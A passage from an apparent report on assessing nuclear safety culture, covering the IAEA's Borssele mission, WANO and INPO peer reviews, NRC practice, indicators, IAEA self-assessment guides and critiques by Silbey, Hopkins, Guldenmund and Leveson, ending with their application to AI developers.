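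The team kept the medians out of its report because readers might have used them to rank plants. This was probably wise, since the numbers came from a few people who had each seen different parts of the plant.

The main safeguard at Borssele was that the assessors described the culture, using Schein's three levels, before comparing it with the IAEA's standards. If they had started with the standards, they might have found only what the standards mention. At the surface level, they saw inconsistency between parts of the organisation. Shared values among staff included "Get it done" and "My opinion is important". The underlying assumptions included "We have control", "We are not very different from other power production companies" and "We are safe".

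The last of these became the central finding. People who assume they are safe have little reason to challenge what they see, and the team thought this belief "condemns the organization to repeat and to maintain the same inconsistencies". This assumption would also have been hard to detect with a questionnaire alone, because staff who believe their plant is safe will give it good marks.

The detailed findings fell under communication, learning, organisational change and leadership. Staff believed that nobody should raise a problem without also offering a solution. The team warned that this could filter out bad news, since the person who notices a fault often can't fix it. A work-planning process had grown from 35 steps to 75 after every department contributed. The plant had had four managers since 2010, and so many reorganisations that when someone mentioned one, colleagues would ask which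 one they meant.

#### Feedback and follow-up

The assessors discussed their findings with senior managers in three workshops during the visit. These discussions let managers correct mistakes and make it harder for them to dismiss the report, but also give them a chance to soften it. SCART teams therefore settled the substance of their recommendations by the final meeting and allowed only editorial changes afterwards. EPZ was free to ignore the advice, because an OSART mission has no enforcement power.

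In response to the IAEA mission's advice, EPZ replaced its split management structure with one chief executive and one plant manager, held regular sessions on nuclear safety for all staff and required managers to spend more time where the work was done. The IAEA returned in December 2016 and November 2017. World Nuclear News' *IAEA sees continuous improvement in safety at Borssele* reports that EPZ had by then addressed all but one of the mission's 30 recommendations and suggestions.

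The follow-up evidence varies in quality. Some of it shows only that EPZ had held meetings, issued procedures and put up posters. The better evidence includes a downward trend in repeat events and the inspectors' own observation that crews now discussed earlier mishaps before starting a job. Workers exceeded the daily radiation limit 28 times in 2016 and twice during the 2017 maintenance shutdown, although the two periods may not be comparable. EPZ also reported that its general assumption had changed from "We are safe" to "Are we safe?". This self-report is weak evidence, because the original assessors said that people held the assumption without being aware of it.

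### Reviews by other operators

WANO, the operators' association, runs a much larger system of visits. The industry formed it in 1989, after Chernobyl, to ensure that such an accident never happened again, as the chairman of the NRC recalled at a meeting in 2002. WANO began reviewing plants in 1991 in a voluntary pilot programme, and members later had to host reviews. Nuclear Engineering International reported more than 500 reviews in an article written after Fukushima.

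Most reviewers are engineers, operators and managers from other nuclear companies. They spend about two weeks comparing the plant with WANO's performance objectives. Rosatom Newsletter's *WANO Peer Review Started at Kursk NPP* describes a team of 27 experts from ten countries at a Russian plant. A visitor who runs a maintenance department in Brazil may know at a glance whether a work order makes sense, and is harder to satisfy with a poor explanation than a generalist inspector.

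WANO now aims to review each plant every four years, with a follow-up after two. It also reviews company headquarters, where decisions about budgets and staffing can affect every plant the company owns. Between visits, WANO analyses performance indicators from each plant to decide how closely to engage with it.

WANO keeps its review reports confidential. The usual argument is that a plant will hide less from reviewers if their findings will not reach the press, its regulator or its competitors. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking whether the reviewers were thorough or whether the plant followed their advice. The IAEA's report on the Borssele plant is public, so outsiders can check both.

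Peer reviewers have no legal power, so pressure on plants has to come from within the industry. After a review, the chief executive of the company receives a confidential numerical rating of the plant. WANO's head told EPRI Journal (2017) that the ratings were meant to strengthen accountability, and that nuclear chief executives should discuss them with one another. A low rating that other executives know about is harder to disregard than a long technical report.

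The American industry had been using this kind of pressure for decades. Nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams combine permanent staff with people on loan from other companies and visit each plant about every two years. INPO grades the plants and tells the companies' chief executives the results at a private meeting. A poor grade hurts a company's reputation and also raises its insurance costs, because the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

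WANO was founded in response to the Chernobyl accident, but its reviews would not cover all of that accident's causes. According to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018), WANO looks at high-level design information but does not evaluate a plant's design or recommend changes to it. Its reviewers might well have noticed the disorderly planning of Chernobyl's test, but the design of the control rods would have been outside their remit.

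### The American regulator

The NRC, unlike WANO and INPO, can fine an operator or close a plant, but it has been cautious about using these powers on safety culture. In a 2011 policy statement, it described the traits of a good safety culture and said it expects everyone it regulates to maintain one. The NRC cannot penalise a company merely for falling short of the statement, because the statement is "not a regulation or rule" (quoted in *Nuclear Safety Culture Assessment*, a guide by the consulting firm Aubrey Daniels International).

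US law protects one part of safety culture by forbidding nuclear employers to dismiss, demote or otherwise punish workers for raising a safety concern with a manager or the NRC. The NRC can act against companies that retaliate, and it also expects companies to maintain a good speak-up climate, in which staff believe they can raise concerns safely. Legal protection does not guarantee that staff will believe this, so assessors still have to find out whether they do.

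The NRC becomes more intrusive as a plant's performance worsens. It places each reactor in a category based on inspection findings and performance indicators. A reactor with a good record gets routine inspections. If the record worsens, the NRC first expects the company to examine whether weaknesses in its safety culture contributed. If the problems are more serious or persist, the company has to bring in independent assessors. The NRC sends its own team to assess safety culture at the worst performers.

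Under the NRC's procedure for that last step, assessors use several methods to look for evidence on every trait in the agency's list. The NRC, rather than the company, picks the focus group members at random, which prevents managers from sending only their most contented staff. If a department is large enough, the NRC holds two groups with different leaders. If both groups describe the same problem, one assessor's questions are less likely to have produced it.

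This graduated approach spares well-run plants from having a regulator judge their attitudes, and it reserves a costly method for plants where something has visibly gone wrong. It depends on cultural problems showing up in the performance record early enough. The standard counterexample is Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant that had a good official record until workers found severe corrosion in the reactor's lid in 2002.

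### Watching people work

All these visits include behavioural observation, and some plants also carry it out on their own. The observer chooses a time when people are likely to reveal their priorities, such as a shift handover, a briefing before a job, a training session in the control-room simulator or a routine meeting between departments. At a handover, an experienced operator would notice if the outgoing crew didn't mention an alarm that had been showing for days, or if the incoming crew heard about it and asked nothing.

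Under the IAEA's SCART rules, observers should be unobtrusive, normally stay no more than an hour, and not start interviewing people. They record who was present, what was discussed, how people behaved and what the atmosphere was like. They write up their notes by the same evening, since they are likely to remember events as more orderly than they were if they wait longer.

A weakness of observation is that people behave better when they are being watched. A plant knows months in advance when an international team is coming, so it can paint the pipes and remind everyone to wear a hard hat. Defenders of observation can reply that other habits are harder to fake. A supervisor who has never invited disagreement will not run a convincing open discussion for a visitor, and reviewers can also read log-books written before the visit.

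Another weakness is that observers may give too much weight to what is easy to see. The ASCOT guidelines treat a well-kept plant as a possible sign of a good safety culture and a neglected one as a warning. The warning is reasonable, but inferring a good safety culture from a tidy plant is riskier, because a manager can keep the floors clean and still neglect the reactor. Observers also see mostly routine work, whereas the decisions that matter most for safety may arise once in several years, often at night.

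Managers can observe their own staff far more often than visitors can, but workers have more to fear from managers. EPZ's managers went into the field more often after the 2014 mission. Such visits can build trust if managers use them to listen and remove obstacles. If managers use the visits to collect violations, workers will learn to be on their guard whenever a manager approaches.

### What indicators can and cannot show

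Indicators provide information between visits. In INSAG-4, the IAEA suggested tracking unplanned shutdowns, radiation exposure, pending work orders and how long safety systems were out of action. Unplanned shutdowns are largely a lagging indicator, since they record trouble that has already happened. A growing number of pending work orders is closer to a leading indicator, because it may show that managers are tolerating faults before those faults cause an accident.

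Most indicators have more than one plausible explanation, and people can improve many of them without improving safety.

| Indicator | What a worrying figure may mean | How the figure can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overdue maintenance | Managers put output ahead of repairs | It falls if planners cancel or reschedule jobs, or if staff stop reporting defects |
| Repeat faults | The plant treats symptoms and leaves the causes | Two faults count as a repeat only if an analyst sees that they have the same cause |
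| Time to close a reported concern | Managers do not take concerns seriously | Someone can close a report before anyone has fixed the problem |
| Near misses reported | Staff are afraid to report, or do not notice | More reports may mean more danger or more honesty |
| Emergency drills held | Managers neglect preparation | The number does not show whether anyone could cope with an emergency |

The average time to close a concern can mislead even when everyone is honest. Suppose staff raise ten concerns, and managers settle nine of them in ten days each. The tenth, about a weakness in the reactor's cooling, has been open for 300 days. The average is still ten days because it includes only closed concerns. A plant should therefore also report the age of its open concerns, and someone should read the oldest.

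Other problems arose in practice at Borssele. In 2014 the plant required managers to report at least ten near misses or minor events a year, and other staff at least two. Such a quota encourages people to report something, but not necessarily anything important. The IAEA's team found that managers in several departments were missing their quotas, and that nobody tracked the information or looked for trends in it. The plant also measured its emergency preparedness by hours of refresher training and numbers of drills. EPZ later acknowledged that these figures measured effort instead of readiness, and by 2017 it was regularly tracking 18 new indicators.

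Indicators are still useful despite these faults. Under the ASCOT guidelines, an unusual figure is a reason for the plant to look for a fault, much as a fever is a reason for a doctor to look for a disease, but indicators do not "measure" safety culture. This works best when managers respond to the figure by asking questions. If they tie bonuses to it, staff have a reason to improve the figure by whatever means is easiest.

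Indicators and visits also compensate for some of each other's weaknesses. An organisation would find it difficult to make four years of maintenance records look good just for a two-week review, and an experienced reviewer can find out whether a backlog fell because repairs were completed or because they were cancelled.

### Whether peers are too lenient

Peer reviewers work for companies that will soon be reviewed themselves. They may go easy on their hosts in the hope of similar treatment, or out of sympathy for people who do the same difficult job. They also share an interest in the industry's reputation, which a harsh finding could damage if it leaked.

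The nuclear industry's answer is that its members suffer for one another's accidents. WANO's head made this point to EPRI Journal, and the aftermath of Fukushima supports it. Germany permanently closed eight reactors after the accident, though no German company had any part in running the Japanese plant. An operator that finds a dangerous weakness at a competitor's plant therefore has a selfish reason to insist on a remedy. This argument holds only if one company's disaster harms the rest, and anyone proposing peer review among AI companies would have to examine whether that is true of their industry.

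Shared exposure is a better reason to have peer review than to trust any particular reviewer. The benefit of a tough finding is spread across the industry, while the few people who deliver it face the awkwardness. This is a reason to use permanent staff, written standards and ratings, as WANO and INPO do, since they make tough findings depend less on individual courage. Shared exposure also does little to correct habits that all the companies have in common, because reviewers are unlikely to object to something their own companies do.

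Visiting experts can be blunt. At Borssele, they told the company that had invited them that its managers lacked trust in one another and that its staff took safety for granted. But the IAEA led that team, and most reviews by operators are secret, so it is hard to know how typical its candour was. A simpler precaution is to control who takes part. SCART excluded reviewers from the host country, whereas WANO's team at Kursk included Russians.

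## The case for self-assessment that interprets rather than scores

Advocates of self-assessment want an organisation's own staff to gather the evidence, work out what it means and discuss it with their colleagues. They think people are more likely to give up an assumption if they have helped to find it. At Borssele, visiting experts found that staff assumed their plant was safe, and told the managers. Any change then depended on people who had learned of the assumption from outsiders. Advocates also doubt that a score can reveal an assumption, since a questionnaire records answers only to the questions its designers thought of.

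### What a score can miss

Schein believed that most culture surveys cover only a few elements of a culture, usually how employees feel about their organisation. He described a company that valued teamwork and whose groups did exercises to reach a consensus, but their decisions did not last. After the meetings, the effective managers made separate deals with the people they depended on. Schein traced this to an assumption, common in American organisations, that only individuals can really be accountable. In a survey, employees might have rated the company highly for teamwork, because the meetings took place and ended in agreement. Finding the explanation required asking groups of employees why the decisions did not last.

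Schein also retold a case from the surgeon Atul Gawande. Rules and persuasion had failed to get doctors to wash their hands often enough. Someone then brought groups of doctors together and sincerely asked them why they didn't do it. They talked about the inconvenience and the lost time, which led, among other things, to the hand-washing dispensers now found throughout hospitals. Schein gave no figures for how much hand-washing increased. The doctors apparently already knew their reasons, so the case supports asking people why they break a rule more than it supports the idea of hidden assumptions.

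The IAEA makes a similar argument in its 2016 guide to self-assessment. An annex describes culture as "essentially impossible to measure", which means that someone has to interpret it. The guide also advises against treating self-assessment as a search for faults, because that makes people defensive and reveals only the surface of the culture. Managers often expect a new policy or procedure to change the culture, but the IAEA says this rarely works if the underlying assumptions stay the same. The IAEA describes its guidance as expert opinion and does not compare organisations that found their own assumptions with those that heard about them from a consultant.

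### Preparing the leaders and the team

The IAEA's procedure has nine steps, four of which come before anyone collects evidence. Senior managers begin with a workshop, where they agree what the assessment will cover, how much staff time it will get and how they will respond to the results. One manager champions the assessment and reports to the others on progress. The others have to stay involved, since staff will notice if managers hand the assessment to a specialist department.

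The managers then choose a team, typically of eight to twelve people. It should represent every level and function, including finance and long-term contractors as well as operations and maintenance, and have at least one specialist in safety culture. Members need to keep what they hear confidential and should not be intent on pursuing a grievance. Most will be new to this kind of work, so they train in interviewing, running group discussions and taking notes that record what happened without judging it.

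In the third step, the team plans the work to disrupt the plant as little as possible. In the fourth, senior managers help explain to staff what the assessment is for and that it is not an audit.

### Collecting the evidence

In the fifth step, the team collects data using five methods in parallel but keeps them separate, so that a striking result from one does not influence what people look for with the others.

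| Method | What it adds | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Document review | How the organisation reasons on paper, for example about the causes of an incident | Staff may have written a document mainly to satisfy a regulator |
| Questionnaire | The views of a large number of people, and differences between groups | It may identify symptoms and miss their causes |
| Interviews | How individuals understand their work, in their own words | They are not anonymous, so people may hold back |
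| Observation | What people do and pay attention to | People behave differently when someone is watching |
| Focus groups | How colleagues form a view together, and who feels free to disagree | One dominant person can steer the discussion |

The IAEA suggests about 20 interviews with some prepared questions and 15 with almost none. An interviewer can start an open interview by asking the person to describe a normal working day, then follow up on whatever they mention. The interviewer writes down the person's words instead of a summary, because a summary already contains an interpretation. This style of interviewing goes back to the Hawthorne studies at Western Electric, an American manufacturer, where researchers let workers talk freely and learned about aspects of the job they had not thought to ask about.

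As an example, the IAEA describes holding one focus group with leaders, one with front-line staff and one with both. A discussion that goes badly can still be useful. In the guide's running case study of an unnamed "Plant X", a senior manager opens a session by talking for several minutes, often interrupts people and tells one participant that they are wrong. The others watch the manager closely before they raise anything new. The team learns little about the session's official topic but a good deal about who can speak freely at Plant X.

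### Describing before judging

The sixth step is the analysis. The people who worked with each method first look for themes individually, then agree on a set for that method. The team then combines the findings from all the methods and looks for recurring themes, contradictions, and differences between groups of staff. If something remains unclear, the team can do a few more interviews. The team finishes a written description of the culture before comparing it with any standard. The 2016 guide uses an older IAEA list of five characteristics for the comparison, but a team could instead use the ten traits of the harmonised model.

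Interpreting behaviour before judging it matters because a judgement tends to end the inquiry. In its guide, the IAEA gives the example of a manager who dismisses a safety concern at a meeting. Most observers would record this as bad leadership and move on. The IAEA advises them to ask first what prompted it, whether the others in the room accepted it, whether it happens regularly and whether it affects decisions. The team can then ask whether the behaviour discourages people from speaking up. If the manager had already answered the same concern three times that week, the problem would be different.

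In another example from the Plant X case, several event reports mention fire doors left open, and each time the plant responded with coaching and a revised procedure. People at the plant may believe that written instructions change behaviour, that the problem has no solution, or that a fire is too unlikely to worry about. At this stage, the reviewer should record only that the problem keeps returning despite coaching and revised procedures.

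As at Borssele, describing the culture first also keeps the team from finding only what the standard mentions. But it is hard to keep description and judgement apart in practice. The IAEA admits that neutrality is a challenge even for experienced assessors, and one of its own examples supports this. The raw themes from a set of focus groups include the minimal participation of young staff. The combined themes, which are still in the descriptive stage, include "limited focus on inclusion and mentoring". "Limited" implies a standard, and none of the raw themes mentions mentoring.

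### An invented example

The following finding is invented. A team wants to know how people at a plant deal with small faults, and collects this evidence:

| Method | What the team recorded | Theme for that method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Document review | Last month the day shift filed 31 fault reports and the night shift filed 4, on the same equipment | The shifts differ in what they write down |
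| Observation | At a handover, an operator told a fitter about a sticking valve. The fitter freed it within the hour, and neither of them wrote anything down | People deal with faults face to face |
| Interviews | "If you want it fixed, ring Marta. If you want it to wait, fill in the form." | The form is for faults that can wait |
| Focus group | People laughed when the facilitator mentioned the form. A new employee asked who Marta was | Staff learn whom to ask through experience |
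| Questionnaire | 91% agreed that they report faults promptly | Staff consider themselves prompt reporters |

The combined theme is that staff handle faults through people they know, and use the form when that fails. They probably assume that a fault is under control once a competent person knows about it. A simpler explanation is that the form is slow and people would use it if it worked better. The team could look for a department where forms get a quick response. If people there still ring a colleague first and never file a report afterwards, the first explanation becomes more plausible.

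The team turns to the traits only at this point. Under "problem identification and resolution", staff should report small faults as well as large ones, and managers should see that they get fixed. The plant does well in one respect, because people notice small faults and repair them quickly. But nobody in management can see that the same type of valve has stuck in four different places, and the system depends on Marta being at work.

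The night shift already knows how to use the form, but a team that had started with the trait would probably have recorded under-reporting on that shift and recommended training in how to use it. A better remedy might be for Marta to log each fault when somebody rings her, and she and the night shift are the people most likely to think of that.

### When two methods disagree

In the invented example, the questionnaire seems to contradict the fault records, until the team realises that staff count a phone call to Marta as a report. Alone, the questionnaire would have suggested that reporting was healthy, and the records would have suggested that the night shift was careless.

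The IAEA describes a similar conflict. Suppose staff give an average answer of 6.7 out of 7 to a question about following procedures, but investigations of past events repeatedly find that operators and maintenance workers did not follow them. Participants in focus groups say that some procedures are hard to use and others are missing. The IAEA suggests that the organisation may have come to accept the risk of avoidable errors, or that it may have an "expert culture", in which experienced people feel sure they can do the job without consulting the procedure.

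Both sources could also be accurate. Suppose staff follow the procedure in 960 out of 1,000 jobs, and two of those jobs go wrong. Of the 40 jobs where they don't follow it, eight go wrong. Staff then comply 96% of the time, yet eight of the ten events involve a procedure that wasn't followed. The team could then usefully ask the people who do those 40 jobs what the jobs have in common.

Averaging the two results would hide all of this. The guide therefore tells teams to compare the conclusions each method leads to and not to turn interviews into numbers. The drawback is that contradictory results can support almost any explanation, so the team has to say what further evidence would count against the one it prefers.

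### Discussing the results

In the last three steps, the team summarises its findings, discusses them with the organisation and leaves the organisation to decide what to do. Senior managers hear the results first, in a workshop. The managers and the team then meet everyone else, including shift workers and contractors. The IAEA prefers discussion to a written announcement, partly because staff may correct the team's interpretation.

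The 2016 guide keeps the report separate from the action plan. The team describes the problems but does not prescribe solutions, because the IAEA wants the people affected to help design the changes. A follow-up 6 to 18 months later checks whether the actions worked, and the IAEA suggests a full assessment every two or three years.

According to the annex, an assessment is valuable if it helps the organisation to develop, and the aim is not to establish a "final truth" about the culture. Insiders should recognise themselves in the description, but they need not all agree with it. This standard is reasonable for an organisation that wants to learn. It is much less useful to a regulator or a neighbour who wants to know whether the plant is safe, because a mistaken interpretation could also lead to a lively discussion. The IAEA also warns against using the results to compare organisations, which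 rules out one of the main attractions of surveys.

### Where it goes wrong

The IAEA lists 17 pitfalls, which fall into three stages.

| Stage | Pitfalls |
| --- | --- |
| Before | Managers don't know what they want from the assessment, underestimate the work, choose people without the skills or credibility, or delegate everything and lose interest. Staff are already stressed or tired of assessments. The approach relies on an instrument instead of involving people. Nobody intends to act on the results |
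| During | The team treats the work as an audit, relies too heavily on one method or finding, breaks its promise of confidentiality, or produces more findings than the organisation can handle |
| After | The organisation can't find effective solutions, uses the results to assign blame, explains away surprises, or treats the results as a report card. Managers keep the findings to themselves or ignore what they imply about their own conduct. They fall back on more training and longer procedures |

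Managers are responsible for many of these, which is a problem because the method depends on their support. The organisations that would benefit most may have the managers least likely to do it properly. A questionnaire run by an outside contractor is less vulnerable because it needs much less of managers' time and goodwill.

### Regulators examine themselves

Regulators assess the culture of the companies they oversee, but before the 2011 Fukushima accident some had not begun to question their own behaviour or its influence on those companies. The IAEA's *Guidelines for Safety Culture Self-Assessment for the Regulatory Body* (2019) adapts the 2016 procedure for regulators, partly because they should set an example and partly because inspectors who have never studied their own culture may lack the confidence to challenge a company about its culture. Senior officials often accept that the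 subject matters but turn to technical questions, with which they are more comfortable.

The IAEA names five prerequisites for self-assessment. Senior managers must understand what culture is and commit to the work. The organization needs a trained team with enough time, and a sponsor in senior management who keeps the team and the managers in contact. Staff must know what will happen and believe their managers will support it.

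There is less to observe at a regulator than at a power plant. Much of the work involves one person at a desk, and an observer at an inspection could distract the inspectors, who might think their own performance was under review. The IAEA therefore directs observers to public hearings and meetings where officials make safety decisions. The document review covers inspection reports and enforcement decisions, which can show how the regulator forms its opinions.

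The guidelines also give examples of remarks that a team might hear at a regulator, such as "mistakes are career stoppers" and "that's typical for this licensee" (a company with a licence to operate). If several inspectors use the second remark, which sounds harmless, to explain a fault, the team might ask whether those inspectors have stopped looking for the cause of faults at companies they know well.

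All this takes a lot of work. The IAEA's sample plan has ten people working full time for 40 days each to carry out 30 interviews, 10 focus groups, 50 observations and 50 document reviews and analyse the results. The Swiss nuclear regulator, ENSI, used similar methods and spent about 8,000 hours on its self-assessment, which ended in 2014. That was about 53 hours for each of its 150 employees, whereas the FAA's survey took the typical respondent less than eight minutes. The work took three years, which the Swiss team later thought was too long. The IAEA reports that ENSI gained valuable insights and acted on them. The IAEA allows smaller regulators to use fewer methods, but warns that an incomplete picture could lead them to wrong conclusions.

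The 2019 version gives managers more control than the original. The team's report now includes a preliminary action plan, and senior managers approve the draft before the rest of the staff see the results. This may make managers more willing to act, but it also lets them soften the team's findings about them.

### Whether insiders can see their own assumptions

The obvious objection to self-assessment is that people who share an assumption are badly placed to notice it. The IAEA accepts much of this, saying that outside interviewers have an advantage in recognising how power works in an organisation because they don't share its unspoken understandings. Insiders know the organisation's language and history and find it easier to put people at ease, but they may also accept as fact a story that everyone there believes.

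The IAEA proposes several safeguards. Independent assessors should join the team for the first few assessments. No one should interview a friend, a close colleague, or anyone above or below them in the same reporting line. Team members should interpret the evidence separately before comparing notes, and look for facts that contradict their first impressions. They should read earlier assessments last, or give them to one person, so that old conclusions do not shape new ones. The team leader should step in when people start to judge too early.

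Most of these precautions work better against personal bias than against shared beliefs. Ten people who have each spent 20 years at the same plant can interpret the evidence separately and still overlook the same thing. Mixing departments helps with assumptions that belong to one profession, such as the maintenance workers' view of the planners, but not with those that everyone on the site holds. Adding an outsider to the team works better for those. Recent recruits may be a less expensive option. Schein recommended watching how a group trains its newcomers and which behaviour it punishes at once, and someone who joined six months ago will still remember both.

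Insiders who analyse a survey can also recognise their colleagues' answers. In the Plant X case, an analyst notices that only one manager strongly disagreed with a questionnaire statement, and thinks it is possible to guess which one. The analyst then looks through that manager's answers to check that he or she had not misread the scale. The IAEA presents this as caution, but staff who heard about it would have good reason to doubt that the next survey was anonymous.

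Under the IAEA's safety requirements, as described in its guidelines for regulators, senior managers must use recognised experts in the self-assessment and also arrange an independent assessment. If the independent assessors reach a different conclusion, the organisation can treat the difference as it would a conflict between two methods, and find out what each group saw that the other missed.

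## The case against treating culture as something to be measured or installed

Advocates of surveys, visits and self-assessment disagree about method, but most hope managers will use the results to improve the culture. That hope is nearly as old as the term "safety culture". *How safety culture can make us think* (Le Coze, 2019) quotes Turner and colleagues, who wanted in 1989 to know how managers could "change and improve existing safety cultures". Some sociologists, psychologists and engineers think the project is misconceived. Their reasons differ and partly conflict, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

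### Power and blame

In *Taming Prometheus*, the sociologist Susan Silbey (2009) reviewed what writers mean by safety culture. She found more than 2,250 articles that used the term between 2000 and 2007, compared with 570 in the decade before. Many treated culture either as a set of attitudes that cause safe behaviour or as something managers can engineer.

Silbey starts from the premise that people in an organisation have conflicting interests and unequal authority, and that its culture grows partly out of those conflicts. If so, describing the culture as one set of shared attitudes leaves out much of what produces it. She adds that this omission tends to shift responsibility downwards, because the attitudes managers try to improve are often those of the people with the least authority.

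Silbey's main example is BP, whose refinery in Texas City exploded in 2005, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170. BP's own inquiry named worker fatigue as one of the root causes. Silbey points out that workers were also tired at BP sites that had no major accident. An independent panel traced the fatigue to managers, who met production targets through routine overtime instead of hiring more people. A programme to improve workers' attitudes could have taught them to watch for tiredness without changing the overtime policy.

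Junior staff often know about a hazard but lack the authority to persuade their superiors that it matters. Yet Silbey found almost no mention of power or conflict in the literature that promotes safety culture. She would rather study how groups with different interests, such as unions and managers, can keep one another in check.

Her historical claim is weaker. She argues that safety culture became popular while governments were dismantling older protections such as strong regulation, and that it suited a period that made individuals responsible for risk. She calls this an affinity and does not claim that one caused the other. The claim fits the nuclear industry poorly, because an intergovernmental agency introduced the idea there and regulators adopted it without giving up their legal powers.

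### What questionnaires reach

Frank Guldenmund, a psychologist at Delft University of Technology, works with Schein's three levels and argues that questionnaires miss the underlying assumptions because they collect only what people can state. In *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture* (2010), he concludes that a survey provides raw material from which someone still has to work out the assumptions.

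He supports this with a pattern in the surveys. A review of 18 papers found that 72% had a management factor, and in most studies such factors account for the bulk of the variation in the answers. Workers on the shop floor rarely deal with senior managers or know what they decide, so Guldenmund thinks these answers mostly express a general feeling about whether management cares. He compares them to an American poll about a bill in Congress that hardly anyone had heard of. People answered anyway, and their answers correlated with their opinion of the government's economic performance.

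The comparison is suggestive, but Guldenmund inferred the general feeling from the pattern of answers and did not test for it separately. A worker whose manager keeps cancelling repairs has a specific reason to give low marks. If Zohar is right that people act on what they think their managers want, even a vague feeling that managers don't care is worth knowing. Guldenmund himself would keep questionnaires as one source among several.

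### Who reports to whom

Andrew Hopkins, an emeritus professor of sociology at the Australian National University, urged safety professionals in 2016 to abandon the idea of safety culture, according to SafetyAtWorkBlog's *The fashion of safety culture*. Leaders can control what people do, he wrote, while "what people think is neither here nor there". In a list of propositions published by Safe Work Australia, he prefers to describe culture as "the ways we do things around here".

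If culture is a way of doing things, an assessor needs to know what keeps people doing things that way. Hopkins says it is the organisation's structure, including reporting lines, the power to refuse and bonus terms. According to Process Safety Training's summary, his book *Organising for Safety* argues that hearts-and-minds campaigns seldom work because they leave the structure unchanged. Decentralised companies let production take precedence over safety, and central control of risk makes this less likely.

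BP is again the standard example. Its Texas City refinery had a manager for process safety, the prevention of explosions, fires and toxic leaks. Engineers Ireland's *Texas City refinery explosion* says this manager did not report to the company's vice president for health, safety and environment. The vice president's staff wrote standards for the sites but played no part in ensuring that the sites met them. Understanding Society's *Safety culture or safety behavior?* (2018) says BP's safety experts still had little power and no strong reporting line to central management before the Gulf of Mexico blowout of 2010.

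Bonuses matter for a similar reason. Hopkins and Maslen argue in the introduction to *Risky Rewards* that before both accidents BP concentrated on personal safety, such as slips and falls, and neglected process safety. A manager whose bonus depends on the injury rate will benefit from better handrails within the year. Replacing a corroded vessel that might explode once in 50 years costs more and will probably never affect the bonus. BP's injury figures were improving before Texas City, and Silbey says this made the company mistakenly confident about its larger risks.

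Hopkins's evidence comes mostly from disasters. To show that decentralisation makes disasters more likely, he would also need to count the decentralised companies that never had one. Monteiro, Hopkins and Melo, in *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, describe three situations at an oil and gas company where decentralisation did harm, but these too are cases with bad outcomes.

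Structure and culture influence each other. Guldenmund gives the example of executives who believe that their staff need constant watching and therefore appoint many supervisors. The supervisors may not share that belief, and may ignore rule-breaking. An organisation chart would show how many supervisors there are, but learning what they do would require talking to them or watching them.

### Controls on hazards

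The engineer Nancy Leveson's approach, known as system safety, begins with hazards rather than people. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) explains the approach. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to an accident if outside conditions are bad enough. Analysts list the hazards, turn each into a constraint that the system must never break, and establish who or what enforces it. The enforcer may be a machine, an operator, a manager or a regulator.

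To enforce a constraint, a controller must have it as a goal, be able to act on the system, get feedback about the system's state, and have an accurate model of how the system works. Accidents often happen when that model no longer matches reality, and they can happen even when every component works as designed.

One hazard at Chernobyl was a reactor with nearly all its control rods fully withdrawn, and the matching constraint was a limit on withdrawal. Feedback existed, since staff at Ignalina had seen in 1983 that inserting the rods could briefly strengthen the reaction, and engineers had announced a limit. But nobody imposed it, and the operators at Chernobyl did not know that inserting the rods could have this effect. An analyst who followed the constraint from the designers to the control room could have found the gap without asking about anyone's attitudes.

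Culture is still one of several means of control in this scheme. Dobbe mentions a culture in which people report problems, alongside physical design, company rules and regulation. The assessor then asks, more narrowly, whether the person who can act on a particular constraint will find out in time if it starts to fail.

The approach works only for hazards that somebody has thought of. Silbey, who has no more faith in engineered controls than in engineered culture, argues that staff adapt every new procedure as they use it, so the organisation keeps drifting away from any description of it. She thinks Leveson and her colleagues are too confident that a control system can gather reliable information about an organisation that changes in this way.

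### Reasoning in a circle

After an accident, investigators often conclude that the organisation had a poor safety culture. If their only evidence is the accident itself, the explanation is circular, because "poor culture" is just another name for whatever went wrong. Managers can make the same mistake in reverse by treating a clean record as proof of a good culture. Silbey writes that safety culture, understood as the absence of accidents, is "observable only when it ceases to exist".

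Silbey's best example comes from research on high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which do dangerous work with few accidents. Early accounts held that these organisations did not learn by trial and error and pursued safety alone. Later accounts praised trial-and-error learning and accepted that the organisations could pursue several goals at once. When an organisation with the features thought to prevent accidents had one anyway, Silbey says, researchers blamed poor management or changed the criteria, so no accident could count against their theory.

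Guldenmund admits that Schein's model has a similar weakness. Behaviour that fits the assumption a researcher attributes to people counts as an expression of it, but the model also allows for behaviour that doesn't fit. He proposes that the researcher write down the suspected assumption, predict a situation in which it must be visible, and then observe that situation. The team at Borssele, for instance, could have predicted that people who assume "We are safe" would dismiss news of an accident at another plant, and then sat in on a meeting where such news came up.

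For a stricter test of whether poor culture leads to accidents, assessors would have to rate a group of organisations in advance using fixed signs, include those that never go on to have an accident, and say beforehand what result would prove them wrong. Suppose they rate 100 plants and call 20 of them weak. If the ratings mean nothing, about a fifth of later accidents should happen at the weak plants. If six of the next ten accidents happened there, luck would be a poor explanation, since it would put six or more there less than 1% of the time. With only two accidents, luck would put both at weak plants about 4% of the time, so even a perfect result would be fairly thin evidence.

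The weak plants might also be older or have less money, and these could be the real causes. A fair comparison therefore needs plants with similar equipment and budgets. This sort of comparison makes BP's explanation of Texas City look doubtful, because its other sites had tired workers too.

Since major accidents are rare, researchers can also study near misses, which give them more cases to count. Scott Sagan, whose work Silbey describes, searched formerly classified archives to learn why no American nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident. He found that there had been repeated near misses. In 1968 a bomber with four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland, and the bombs' conventional explosives went off without causing a nuclear explosion. Near misses are easier to hide than major accidents, and Sagan found that rivalry between military groups and fear of publicity had kept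 information about them from spreading.

### Culture as an operating system

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply these arguments to AI. They restate Silbey's warning in their own words, cautioning against treating culture "like an operating system to be installed". In their view, a culture makes some actions possible and legitimate but does not carry them out.

Their example is a junior pilot who overrules a senior one. Culture may permit this, but the decision will stand only if the company has already agreed to accept a short-term loss, such as a delay, to avoid a disaster. A developer could likewise train its staff to raise concerns about a model and still release it on schedule. Kroll and colleagues list patterns that would make this likely: targets that reward releases and growth, safety reviewers without a veto, and research on harms that must pass through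 the legal and public relations departments. They offer these as general symptoms of the industry, so an assessor would still need to check for them at any given company.

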